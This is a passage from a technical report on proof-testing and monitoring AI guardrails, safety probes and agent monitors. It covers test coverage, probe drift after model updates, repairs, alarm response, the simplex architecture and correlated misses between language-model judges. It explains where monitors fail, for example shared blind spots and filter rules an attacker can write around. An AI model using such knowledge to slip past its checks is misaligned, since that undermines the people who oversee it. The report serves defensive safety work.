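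A further condition fails completely for a chatbot. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* restricts the formula to equipment that has to act at most once a year, and asks that

demand rate × test interval ≪ 1

so that a test usually finds the failure before an emergency does. For the chatbot, the product is 1,000 harmful prompts a day times seven days, or 7,000. The formula still gives the share of time for which the guardrail is weakened, but the test cannot come first. It can only limit how many harmful prompts get through.

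### Failures that the test cannot reveal

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Chapter 11. Imperfect Proof-Testing*, list what a perfect test requires. The test conditions must be the same as in real use, the test must reveal every hidden failure without causing new ones, and the repair must leave the function as good as new. They consider this unrealistic, though sometimes close enough. If a test can reveal only a share *c* of the failures, and a rarer and more thorough examination every *T*′ finds the rest, then

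average unavailability ≈ *c* × λ*T*/2 + (1 − *c*) × λ*T*′/2

In HSE's illustrative example, a valve has 0.016 dangerous failures a year, and the plant can test it fully only every four years, when it shuts down. With full tests alone, the average unavailability is 3.2%. Operators can also move the valve part of the way every three months, which shows whether it sticks but not whether it closes tightly. These partial tests can reveal 0.009 of the 0.016 failures a year, and they reduce the unavailability to 1.5%. Even hourly partial tests would not bring it below 1.4%, because nearly all of the remaining unavailability comes from failures that partial tests cannot reveal.

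The guardrail's test set has the same limitation. Suppose the stored prompts can reveal 70% of damaging changes, and the company finds the other 30% only in a yearly review with newly written prompts. The guardrail is then weakened 15.7% of the time with weekly tests and 15.1% with daily tests. The company would gain much more by adding prompts in a missing language than by testing more often. Similarly, carmakers can replay recorded sensor data to test the software behind an emergency brake, but this does not test the brake itself.

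Rausand and Lundteigen point out that engineers use "test coverage" to mean either the share of failures that a test can reveal or the chance that a test reveals a failure that is present. The difference matters when a test is repeated. If each weekly test has an independent 90% chance of revealing a loss, two tests in a row will both miss it only 1% of the time. But a guardrail that always gives the same text the same score will produce the same result every week on the same stored prompts. If those prompts miss a loss in the first week, they will still miss it in the tenth, so repeating the test can reveal it only if some of the prompts are new.

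### How many cases a test needs

For some functions, a single miss is unacceptable, for example when a filter has to block a short list of known instructions for making weapons. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all of *n* independent cases is (1 − *m*)*ⁿ*. The largest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *m*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, which gives *m* ≈ 3/*n*

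A filter that catches all of 300 known cases has a miss rate below about 1%, but one that catches all of 30 could still miss 10%. If a filter misses one of *n* cases, the upper limit on its miss rate rises to about 4.7/*n*.

The chatbot's guardrail misses a quarter of harmful prompts even when it works as intended, so the company has to look for a fall from 75%. Let *p*₀ be the normal rate and *p*₁ the rate it wants to detect. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the change, the usual approximation is

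*n* = [1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 1.282 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

| Change to detect | Test cases needed |
|---|---|
| True-positive rate from 75% to 37.5% | 13 harmful |
| True-positive rate from 75% to 57% | 56 harmful |
| True-positive rate from 75% to 70% | about 680 harmful |
| False-positive rate from 1% to 2% | about 1,200 harmless |
| False-positive rate from 1% to 0.5% | about 2,600 harmless |

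The fall to 57% is what a half-point drop in all scores caused in the bell-curve detector. With 56 cases, the company would raise an alarm if the guardrail caught 36 or fewer. Measuring false positives takes far more cases because they are rare. Among 1,200 harmless prompts, a rate of 1% produces only about 12 flags, and chance alone often moves that number by three or four.

These sample sizes assume that the company knows the normal rate exactly. If it estimated the 75% from a test of the same size, both tests need about 117 harmful cases to detect the fall to 57%. The company can use fewer if it runs the same prompts before and after a change and compares the verdicts prompt by prompt. If ten prompts change from caught to missed and none changes the other way, chance is an unlikely explanation, since ten coin tosses all come up heads only about once in 1,000 attempts.

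### Checking an updated probe with stored harmless prompts

After a backbone update, the company could count how many of its stored harmless prompts now reach the probe's threshold. Shire and Kim propose an alternative, the estimated-rate check, which uses the scores of all the stored prompts and not just the few near the threshold. If μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of these scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ those after it, the check computes

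*G* = [1 − Φ((*T* − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((*T* − μ₀)/σ₀)]

Here *T* is the frozen threshold, and Φ again gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The top of the fraction is the false-positive rate that a bell curve would have after the update, and the bottom is the rate it would have had before. The check raises an alarm if *G* is at least 2 or at most 0.5. (Shire and Kim average *G* over five probes trained on different samples.)

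With the bell-curve detector's threshold at 2.326, an update that raises all harmless scores by 0.2 gives *G* = 1.7, which does not trigger an alarm. An increase of 0.3 gives *G* = 2.1, which does.

Shire and Kim compared this check with others on their first group of updates, at every second layer of each model, which gave 156 cells. They counted a cell as damaged if the false-positive rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half on harmless prompts that the check had not used. About 103 cells were damaged.

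| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count at the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on the stored prompts' scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |

The AUROC rule applies Duan's criteria, which are a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 or an AUROC below 0.70. Only two of the 156 cells met either criterion.

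The KS test has the opposite weakness, because it responds to any difference between the old and new scores, even in the middle of the distribution, where there is no threshold. With 1,000 prompts before and after, the test detects a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. That shift would raise the bell-curve detector's false-positive rate only from 1% to 1.5%.

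False alarms matter more when damage is rare. In this experiment, two-thirds of the cells were damaged. If only one update in 20 were damaged, the estimated-rate check would correctly flag 46 out of 1,000 updates and wrongly flag about 97. The KS test would correctly flag 48 and wrongly flag about 430, and engineers might soon stop investigating its alarms.

The estimated-rate check did not clearly beat simple counting. Using every score reduces the effect of chance, but real scores do not follow a bell curve exactly, which seems to roughly offset that benefit. Shire and Kim give no margins of error for these percentages, and cells from the same update are not independent. The check was also less reliable when they artificially moved every score by a fixed amount, catching 95.1% of the damaged cases but clearing only 56.8% of the others. A company with several thousand stored harmless prompts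 therefore has little reason to use the check instead of counting.

### Why harmless prompts can't verify detection

Neither the estimated rate nor the direct count uses any harmful prompts. If an update lowers only the harmful prompts' scores, by one point, the bell-curve detector's true-positive rate falls from 75% to 37%, but μ₁, σ₁ and the count of false positives stay the same, so *G* is 1, the value for no change.

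The false-positive rate is still useful because many updates move the scores of harmless and harmful inputs in the same direction. The true-positive rate rose in all ten of Shire and Kim's main cells where the false-positive rate at least doubled, and it halved in the one cell where the false-positive rate collapsed. But the two rates don't always move together, so a normal false-positive rate is no evidence that the probe still catches harm.

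Some of Shire and Kim's updates that deliberately damaged the detection of one category of harm set off neither the AUROC rule nor the estimated-rate check. They then tried a check with "canaries", 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category that they had kept out of every other part of the attack experiment. This check raises an alarm if the true-positive rate in any category falls too far. At the stronger attack setting, eight models had lost at least ten points of detection in the target category even after a threshold reset, and the canary check flagged all eight.

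Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the attack's results, and they set the alarm limit so that it would raise no false alarms on their 603 clean comparisons. The perfect score is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. In four of nine cases, the canaries' estimate of the loss was also off by more than a factor of 1.5, and canaries can reveal losses only in the categories they cover. Even so, a few dozen labelled prompts revealed a loss that could not have been found with any number of harmless prompts.

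### Resetting, realigning or retraining a probe

| Repair | What the company needs | Effect on the ranking | Effect on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Harmless prompts like those that set the old threshold | None | Returns to its target on average |
| Realign the activations | The internal states of both models for the same prompts, without labels | Recovered in all 111 of Duan's repair-relevant cells | Often still off target |
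| Retrain the probe | Labelled harmless and harmful prompts | Mostly recovered | Requires a new threshold |

To reset the threshold, the company scores its stored harmless prompts on the new backbone and picks the score that 1% of them reach. It needs the text of the prompts for this, because the old scores alone are useless. In Shire and Kim's nine cells from the first group, resetting on 1,000 stored prompts returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

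A single reset is less exact than this average because the new threshold depends on about ten high-scoring prompts. The true rate will usually fall between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 5,000 stored prompts, the range narrows to about 0.7–1.3%. The company also has to measure the result on other harmless prompts, because the ones it used for the reset will give 1% whatever the true rate is.

Resetting the threshold does not always restore the old true-positive rate. For the Mistral update with the largest rise in false positives, the reset reduced the true-positive rate from 79.1% to 35.1%, slightly below the 39.6% before the update. In most of the other cells, the true-positive rate after the reset was close to its old level or above it. If the scores for harmful cases have fallen towards those for harmless ones, no threshold can restore both the old true-positive rate and the old false-positive rate.

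A company could reset the threshold without storing any data by choosing the value at which the probe flags the same share of live traffic as before, but this works only while the share of harmful prompts is constant. When that share rose from 1% to 5% between the two measurements, the threshold rose too, and the true-positive rate fell to about 21–23% in seven of the nine cells and to about 32% in the other two. Corrupted reference data can also make a reset fail, which is another reason to write-protect the stored prompts.

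Another repair recalculates the means and standard deviations that the probe uses to rescale the hidden states. The original means came from equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so they lay between the two groups. Means recalculated from ordinary traffic, which is mostly harmless, lie among the harmless prompts, so every prompt looks more harmful by comparison. In eight of the nine cells, this left the false-positive rate further from its target than no repair did. Recalculating from the balanced set on which Shire and Kim had trained the probe returned the rate to between 1.0 and 1.7 times its target.

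### Why realignment can succeed and still miss the target

Realignment keeps the old probe and converts the new backbone's hidden states into approximations of the old one's. Engineers run the same prompts through both models and fit a map *A* from each prompt's new state to its old one. The probe then scores *A* × (new state).

Duan tested this on 216 cells as one of five options, ordered by the resources they require: no repair, realignment, recalibrating the scores, training a small classifier on a few labels, and full retraining. Each cell got the first option that recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. In 105 cells, the loss was too small to need a repair. Realignment was enough in the other 111, so no cell needed the last three options.

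The criterion is lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 would count as repaired at 0.90. Recovery was much better than that for the tasks with the most repaired cells. Probes for personal information returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and probes for harmful requests returned to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951. When Duan used maps fitted to shuffled pairs of prompts, or random rotations, the probes got worse, so the benefit must have come from the match between the two models' states.

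Shire and Kim also found that realignment preserved AUROC, although their probes had hardly lost any. They then measured the false-positive rate at the old threshold for two types of map, each tested on three groups of nine cases. A ridge map, a form of linear regression, left the rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. A Procrustes map, which can only rotate or reflect the states, did so in 13.

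Both findings can be true because they concern different properties of the scores. Suppose a map recovers the old scores of the bell-curve detector but shrinks them all by 15%, so that the harmless ones have a standard deviation of 0.85 and the harmful ones are centred on 2.55. The order of the scores is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.983. But at the threshold of 2.326, the false-positive rate is 0.3% and the true-positive rate is 60%. This repair would be a complete success by Duan's standard but a failure by Shire and Kim's.

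Regression maps often shrink their outputs like this, but the example is only an illustration. Shire and Kim predicted how much each map would shrink the scores, but the prediction failed. The two studies also repaired different damage, because Duan's cells had lost some of their ranking and Shire and Kim's had not. A company can combine the two repairs by realigning a probe that has lost its ranking and then resetting its threshold.

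If the company has kept its labelled training prompts, retraining makes more sense than its place at the top of the ladder suggests. The company can run those prompts through the new backbone and fit a new linear probe without labelling any more prompts. In Shire and Kim's updates, retraining changed the AUROC by a median of only 0.002, so it would have gained little. It is the more direct solution when fine-tuning has damaged the ranking. In either case, the new probe needs a new threshold and a test on labelled prompts that were not used to train it.

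Bakker and Louizos's anchored probes avoid some of this work because, when the model changes, they need only a pass over the anchor prompts, without labels. But their results again show that AUROC can overstate how well a repair worked. When they moved probes between unrelated models and measured the true-positive rate at a 10% false-positive rate, the losses were larger than the AUROC had suggested, especially for safety monitoring. A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate would be an even harder test.

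### Predicting which probes will fail

A company with one probe can test it after every update, but a provider with hundreds of probes on dozens of fine-tuned models may have to decide which to test first. Duan trained models to predict how much AUROC each probe would lose, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model. That information included the monitoring task, the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and how far apart the harmful and harmless prompts lay in the old model's internal states.

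A table of averages, such as the mean loss for each type of update at each layer, can capture much of the pattern, so Duan compared the predictions with the best such table. The figures are rank correlations between predicted and actual losses, where 1 would mean that the predicted order of the probes was entirely correct.

| Left out of the training data | Best table of averages | Learned prediction |
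|---|---|---|
| A whole family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One monitoring task | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One of the two models | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The prediction helps most with an unfamiliar type of update. It barely helps with an unfamiliar model, which is perhaps the more common situation, and two models are too few to learn how models differ. A provider that could test only 30% of its probes would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large losses by using the prediction to choose which probes to test than by using simpler methods.

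Duan presents the prediction as a way to set priorities, not as a substitute for testing. The prediction covers only losses of AUROC, so a probe at the bottom of the priority list could still have a false-positive rate ten times its target. Even low-priority probes therefore need the quick count of false positives on stored harmless prompts.

### Test sets that age or leak into training

A fixed test set becomes less representative as users change. It lacks new slang, new products and new kinds of attack, and some of its old labels become wrong, as they would for the slimming product whose usual dose turned out to be dangerous. In Rausand and Lundteigen's terms, the test conditions drift away from the conditions of use. The results don't show this, because an unchanged guardrail gets the same score on the same prompts.

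The company needs both a fixed set of test prompts and a fresh one. If the score on the fixed set falls, something in the system has changed. If that score holds but newly collected prompts give a worse one, the traffic has probably changed, or the new prompts are harder. Moderators' decisions, user reports and incidents can supply new cases, though these sources overrepresent harm that somebody has already noticed. When the company replaces old prompts, it should run both versions of the set on the same guardrail once, so that it doesn't blame the guardrail for a lower score caused by harder prompts.

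Leakage makes the result look better than it should. Suppose a guardrail's true-positive rate has fallen from 75% to 57%, but its developers have unknowingly trained it on a fifth of the test prompts, and it now catches all of those. The test shows

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 57% ≈ 66%

so half of the loss is hidden. Detecting the remaining nine points takes about 200 harmful cases, where 56 would have been enough without the leak.

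Shire and Kim found that test data had leaked into their training data even though they had checked for overlap. Before fine-tuning a model on a set of safety conversations, they removed 7,598 examples whose prompt also appeared in their test data. However, they checked only the prompt field, and other user messages in the conversations also contained test items. In the longest training run, 810 conversations contained 763 different test items, including nearly 8% of the harmless test prompts and 6% of the harmful ones.

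Their main conclusion about safety fine-tuning held when they removed the affected items, and a second safety dataset without such exact matches supported it. But on the remaining items, the estimated-rate check cleared 78.4% of undamaged cells in the safety fine-tunes, down from 98.7%. They do not know why, and the explanation they had recorded in advance was wrong. They also could not rule out paraphrased copies, which an exact search does not find.

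The chatbot company has less control than they did, because another organisation trained the backbone and the company can't search the training data. Published test sets are the most likely to be in that data, since anyone who collects text from the web may include them. Prompts that the company writes itself and never publishes are safer, as long as nobody sends them to an outside provider that trains on its customers' inputs. The company also has to keep them out of its own fine-tuning data, which is easy to forget if the proof test logs end up in the same database as ordinary conversations.

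## Responding to an alarm and keeping back-ups independent

A failed proof test protects nobody until someone acts on the result. While engineers investigate, decide what to do and install a repair, harmful prompts keep getting through. An alarm prevents the harm entirely only if

detection delay + decision time + time to reach a safe state < time until harm

The table shows this budget for the chatbot's guardrail, an agent with tool access, and a car that brakes at 8 m/s². The times are illustrative assumptions.

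| Problem and response | Detection | Decision | Reaching a safe state | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail loses half its detections; weekly proof test | 3.5 days on average | 1 day | 2 hours | About 1,700 more harmful prompts get through |
| Agent publishes a password; a monitor reads its log every minute | 30 seconds on average | 5 minutes | 1 minute | The password is public for 6.5 minutes |
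| Obstacle ahead at 100 km/h; the driver brakes | 0.3 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 3.5 seconds | The car travels 98 metres |
| Obstacle ahead at 100 km/h; software brakes | 0.3 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 3.5 seconds | The car travels 59 metres |

For the guardrail, where harm starts at once, daily tests reduce the extra prompts to about 590. Most of the remaining delay is the day spent deciding. If a program reinstalls the previous version within 15 minutes of a failed test, the number of extra prompts falls to about 190.

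An agent can do irreversible damage in one step. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) gives the examples of deleting a live database and copying a password to a public site. A monitor that reads logs afterwards is too late to prevent such damage. A gate can hold each action until a check is complete, so that the check finishes before any damage is done. Harmless actions have to wait too, and a two-second check adds ten minutes to a task with 300 actions.

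If an obstacle first becomes visible at 80 metres, the software stops the car in time, but a driver who has to brake hits the obstacle at about 61 km/h. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, the car hits the obstacle at about 44 km/h even if the software brakes. An alarm about poor visibility therefore has to slow the car before any obstacle appears, to about 90 km/h if the software does the braking and about 60 km/h if the driver does.

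### What to specify for each alarm

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other machines with learned software, lists five things that designers should specify for every condition they monitor. This report added the examples in the table.

| What to specify | Chatbot guardrail | Car camera |
|---|---|---|
| The assumption | The guardrail catches at least 70% of harmful prompts | The camera can see at least 80 metres ahead |
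| The signal and how often it updates | Number of 200 stored harmful prompts caught, every day | Estimated visibility, ten times a second |
| The threshold or decision rule | Fewer than 130 caught | Below 80 metres for half a second |
| The response and its deadline | Reinstall the last qualified release within 15 minutes | Slow to 60 km/h within 5 seconds |
| Who confirms or resolves the event | The engineer on duty | The car's control software, then the driver |

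The survey also recommends watching for gradual decline. A robot whose safety filter activates more often each week may be losing its safety margin, even if no single event counts as a failure. Because monitors can fail too, protection that has to act immediately must not depend on a remote monitoring service.

### Responses and their costs

A monitor's warning does not always require a protective response. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, point out that engineers can ignore a misclassification that does not affect what the vehicle does, and that a monitor that warns about every input makes a neural network safe but useless. Between these extremes, the choice depends on what caused the problem and the drawbacks of the response.

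| Response | When it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block the release | An update fails its tests before it reaches users | Users wait for improvements and security fixes |
| Return to the previous version | An update has already caused the loss | Old faults come back |
| Abstain and send the case to a person | The classifier is unsure about a small share of cases | Delays and reviewers' time |
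| Restrict tools | An agent's monitor has weakened | The agent completes fewer tasks |
| Switch to a simpler controller | A machine has to keep operating safely | Lower performance |

Rolling back means restoring the whole qualified release, because nobody has tested the old backbone with the new threshold. A rollback doesn't help if the traffic has changed, because the old guardrail would also miss the new attacks.

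For agents, Kasneci and Kasneci propose three levels of freedom. Low-risk actions can run automatically, medium-risk actions need a person's explicit confirmation, and high-risk actions need independent verification. A company could respond to an alarm by moving some actions up one level, so that the agent can still search files on its own but needs approval to edit them.

Stopping can be dangerous. The embodied-AI survey mentions robots that are balancing, supporting a person or holding a hazardous object. For them, the safest available state may be a slow retreat or a stable grip. It can also be dangerous for a chatbot to go silent while a user describes suicidal thoughts, and a fixed message with a hotline number would be a better fallback. The survey recommends limiting automatic recovery attempts and resuming normal operation only after someone has resolved the cause and renewed the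 system's authority to act.

### The simplex architecture

In the simplex architecture, engineers build the fallback before they need it. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and update controllers during operation. It has three parts:

- a high-performance controller, such as a neural network, that nobody has proved safe
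- a safe controller that is simple enough to verify
- a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority, without trying to verify it fully.

The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still recover. Suppose that a delivery robot approaches a wall at speed *v* and the safe controller brakes with a deceleration of *a*. Ignoring reaction time, it can stop within the distance *d* to the wall if

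*d* ≥ *v*² / (2*a*)

If engineers have verified a deceleration of only 1 m/s², the robot may travel at no more than 2 m/s when it is 2 metres from the wall. If the brakes can actually achieve 3 m/s², about 3.5 m/s would have been safe. The robot is slower than necessary because the verified limits are cautious. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) try to reduce this unnecessary slowness by calculating the recoverable region for the current conditions and choosing among several safe controllers. Their mobile robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when its high-performance controller was a network trained by imitation.

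The architecture suits systems whose learned part changes often. The proof covers only the safe controller and the switching rule, so a new version of the neural network does not invalidate it. The emergency brake in Terrosi and colleagues' simulation had no such proof, and its coverage fell as the driving software changed. But a proof that the system avoids walls does not show that it will avoid a cyclist who swerves. The monitor also needs correct measurements, and it may switch too late if it uses the same faulty camera as the learned controller.

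Unnecessary switches are another drawback. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, that reduces them by having the safe controller send limited information to the complex, learned controller. As long as information flows only in that direction, the safe controller does not depend on the learned one.

A chatbot can fall back on a fixed message or a smaller model, but nobody has an equation for how close a conversation is to causing harm, so the company has to use tests to decide when to switch. It also has to test the fallback model's refusals.

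### When reviewers can't keep up

Sending cases to people works only if there are enough people. Suppose the chatbot company has 20 reviewers, who each work eight hours a day and spend two minutes on each flag. Together they can review 4,800 flags. The Mistral update with the largest rise in false positives would have this effect at a million prompts a day:

| | Before the update | After the update |
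|---|---|---|
| Flags a day | about 10,500 | about 152,000 |
| Harmful prompts among them | about 400 | about 790 |
| Share of flags that reviewers reach | 46% | 3% |
| Harmful prompts that reviewers see | about 180 | about 25 |

The probe catches twice as many harmful prompts, but reviewers see far fewer of them. If the application releases messages that nobody has reviewed by a deadline, the probe failing closed causes the whole system to fail open. If it keeps them blocked, almost 150,000 harmless messages a day go unanswered. Reviewing the highest-scoring messages first would help in this case, because the update hardly changed the AUROC.

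False alarms also affect how carefully people review flags. After the update, a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 99.5% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI system more than it deserves, and notes that some decisions happen too fast for human review. Kasneci and Kasneci add that review is only a formality if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. The company can check its reviewers as it checks its guardrail, by mixing known harmful prompts into their queue.

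The value of a cautious filter therefore depends on the people who review the cases it refers to them. In Yang's experiment, one language model referred 47 of 560 agent actions for human review when it should have blocked them. Its miss rate is 1.4% if reviewers catch all of those cases, about 5.6% if they catch half, and 9.8% if they catch none.

The embodied-AI survey recommends showing a person who has to take over a machine its current state, the hazard, the task in progress, the system's limits, the available actions and the remaining time. Designers should measure how long a takeover takes under a realistic workload, since an alert operator in a laboratory may respond much faster than one who has already dismissed 50 alarms that day.

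### Who may stop a release

Responsibility, the last item on the survey's list, is easy to leave vague. The survey warns that when people share control without clear rules, each may expect someone else to act. Redwood suspected a similar problem in Anthropic's training errors, where apparently nobody was responsible for checking every environment.

A sensible rule for the chatbot company is to let the engineer on duty stop a release alone, but to require test results and a second person's approval to restart it. Stopping should be easier than restarting because an unnecessary stop before release delays an improvement by perhaps a day, while a damaged guardrail left in service lets through 375 more harmful prompts a day. The engineer should not report to the manager whose deadline depends on the release, because that manager has a reason to call a failed test a false alarm.

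The rule needs an exception for urgent fixes. Taking the live chatbot offline is a bigger decision than blocking an update, because people may depend on the service. The company can decide in advance which failures justify going offline, such as a weapons filter that misses any of its known cases.

The company has less control when a supplier hosts the model, because a right to stop an update is of little use if the supplier removes the previous version the same day.

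### Two filters that miss the same prompts

A back-up filter can protect users while people are still deciding, but only if it catches what the main filter misses. The chance that both miss a harmful prompt is

joint miss rate = (miss rate of A) × (share of A's misses that B also misses)

Suppose filters A and B each miss 10% of harmful prompts. If their errors are independent, B misses 10% of the prompts that A misses, and the joint miss rate is 10% × 10% = 1%. If B misses half of the prompts that A misses, the joint miss rate is 10% × 50% = 5%. Of the 1,000 harmful prompts the chatbot receives each day, 50 then get past both filters instead of 10. If B misses the same prompts as A, it adds nothing, and 100 get through.

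The assumption of independence matters more as layers are added. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which independent safety techniques each fail with a probability of 0.1 and all fail together with a probability of one in ten billion. These figures imply ten techniques. If just one in 100 failures of the first technique has a cause that also disables the other nine, the probability of total failure is at least 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000, which is ten million times as high.

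A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several safeguards at once. Engineers describe its likelihood with the beta factor, β, the probability that a cause which disables one safeguard also disables the others. Suppose the guardrail and the probe each have a hidden failure 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together for about an hour a year. If β is 10%, meaning that one damaging change in ten affects both, they are down together for about nine hours a year. Adding a filter as a third safeguard barely helps if the same changes affect it too.

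### Correlated errors between language models

Yang measured how often different safety checks missed the same actions, using 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which a check should have blocked. The checks were a set of 174 text-matching rules and several language models acting as judges. In these results, a request for human review counts as a catch.

| Pair | Misses alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses measured |
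|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet | 10.5% and 17.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Rules and Claude Sonnet | 13.4% and 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Haiku shared 29 of Opus's 59 misses, which is almost exactly the half in the example above. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

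*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For Haiku and Opus, *n* = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of an independent layer. Using a judge from a different supplier hardly helped. Pairs that included a DeepSeek judge were equivalent to 1.3 to 1.4 independent layers, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 for pairs of Claude models.

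The reason for the shared misses is uncertain. Some actions may be hard for any judge to recognize as dangerous, and depending on the method, this explains between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses. Yang found no sign that the rules' errors were linked to the judges' errors, but the data were too few to establish independence. The developers had tuned or patched the rules using two of the three collections of actions. On the third, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions. Nobody in the experiment tried to evade the checks, but an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

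Improving one filter may not improve the combination. Adding a pack of rules reduced the rule set's own misses by a fifth, but any three of the judges together had already caught every additional prompt the new rules caught. The chatbot company should therefore record which stored prompts each safety function misses and count the prompts that all of them miss, because that count cannot be worked out from their separate miss rates.

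*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that correlated errors are common among language models. It compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, against 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on the other, against 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even those from different companies. These figures measure how often wrong answers match when both models are wrong, so they do not give the joint miss rate of two safety filters. But they are a reason to doubt that better models will be more independent judges.

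Similar failures occur in software. John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in the 1980s that programs different people had written independently failed on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs that coding agents had written, using 23 models and three programming languages, and also found substantial common failures. If a company has one model write its guardrail's code and another test it, both models may therefore miss the same bug.

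### What the monitor and the monitored model share

A shared backbone creates the closest link. The chatbot's probe uses the states of the same network that produces the refusals, so one fine-tune can both shift the probe's threshold and weaken the refusals. A guardrail fine-tuned from another copy of that backbone avoids this as long as nobody updates that copy, but it may still inherit the backbone's blind spots.

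Shared training data can have the same effect in models that look unrelated. If neither the backbone nor the guardrail was trained on harmful requests in some language, the backbone may answer a request in that language and the guardrail may pass it. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. The overrating was greatest for models from the judge's own provider or family. A monitor that shares the chatbot's error about a drug's safe dose would approve the chatbot's answer.

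A shared supplier can change both parts at once, or change one without notice. Yang requested one version of Claude Opus as a judge but received an older one for 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was a field in each reply that named the model. If the company does not record that field, it can't tell which version checked a given message.

The company can reduce these links by combining filters that work in different ways, such as a language model and a list of fixed patterns. It can also update the backbone and the guardrail in different weeks, so that a bad update leaves one of them unchanged. For physical machines, *Synergistic Simplex* recommends different algorithms or sensors, since copies of the same learned component remain vulnerable to the same design faults. A back-up camera helps if the first camera's lens breaks, but fog obscures the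 view of both.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that, because single safeguards have limitations, combining several "may be needed" to prevent certain harms, for example by using a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors. Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly use such combinations and that attacks succeed less often than before, but still at a relatively high rate. They also report that there is limited evidence on how well safeguards work in varied real use.

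Attackers can try more than once, which makes correlated misses more harmful. In the report's figures for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, an attack counts as successful if any of ten attempts works. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past both filters, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 9.6%. With the 5% joint miss rate from the example, it is 40%.
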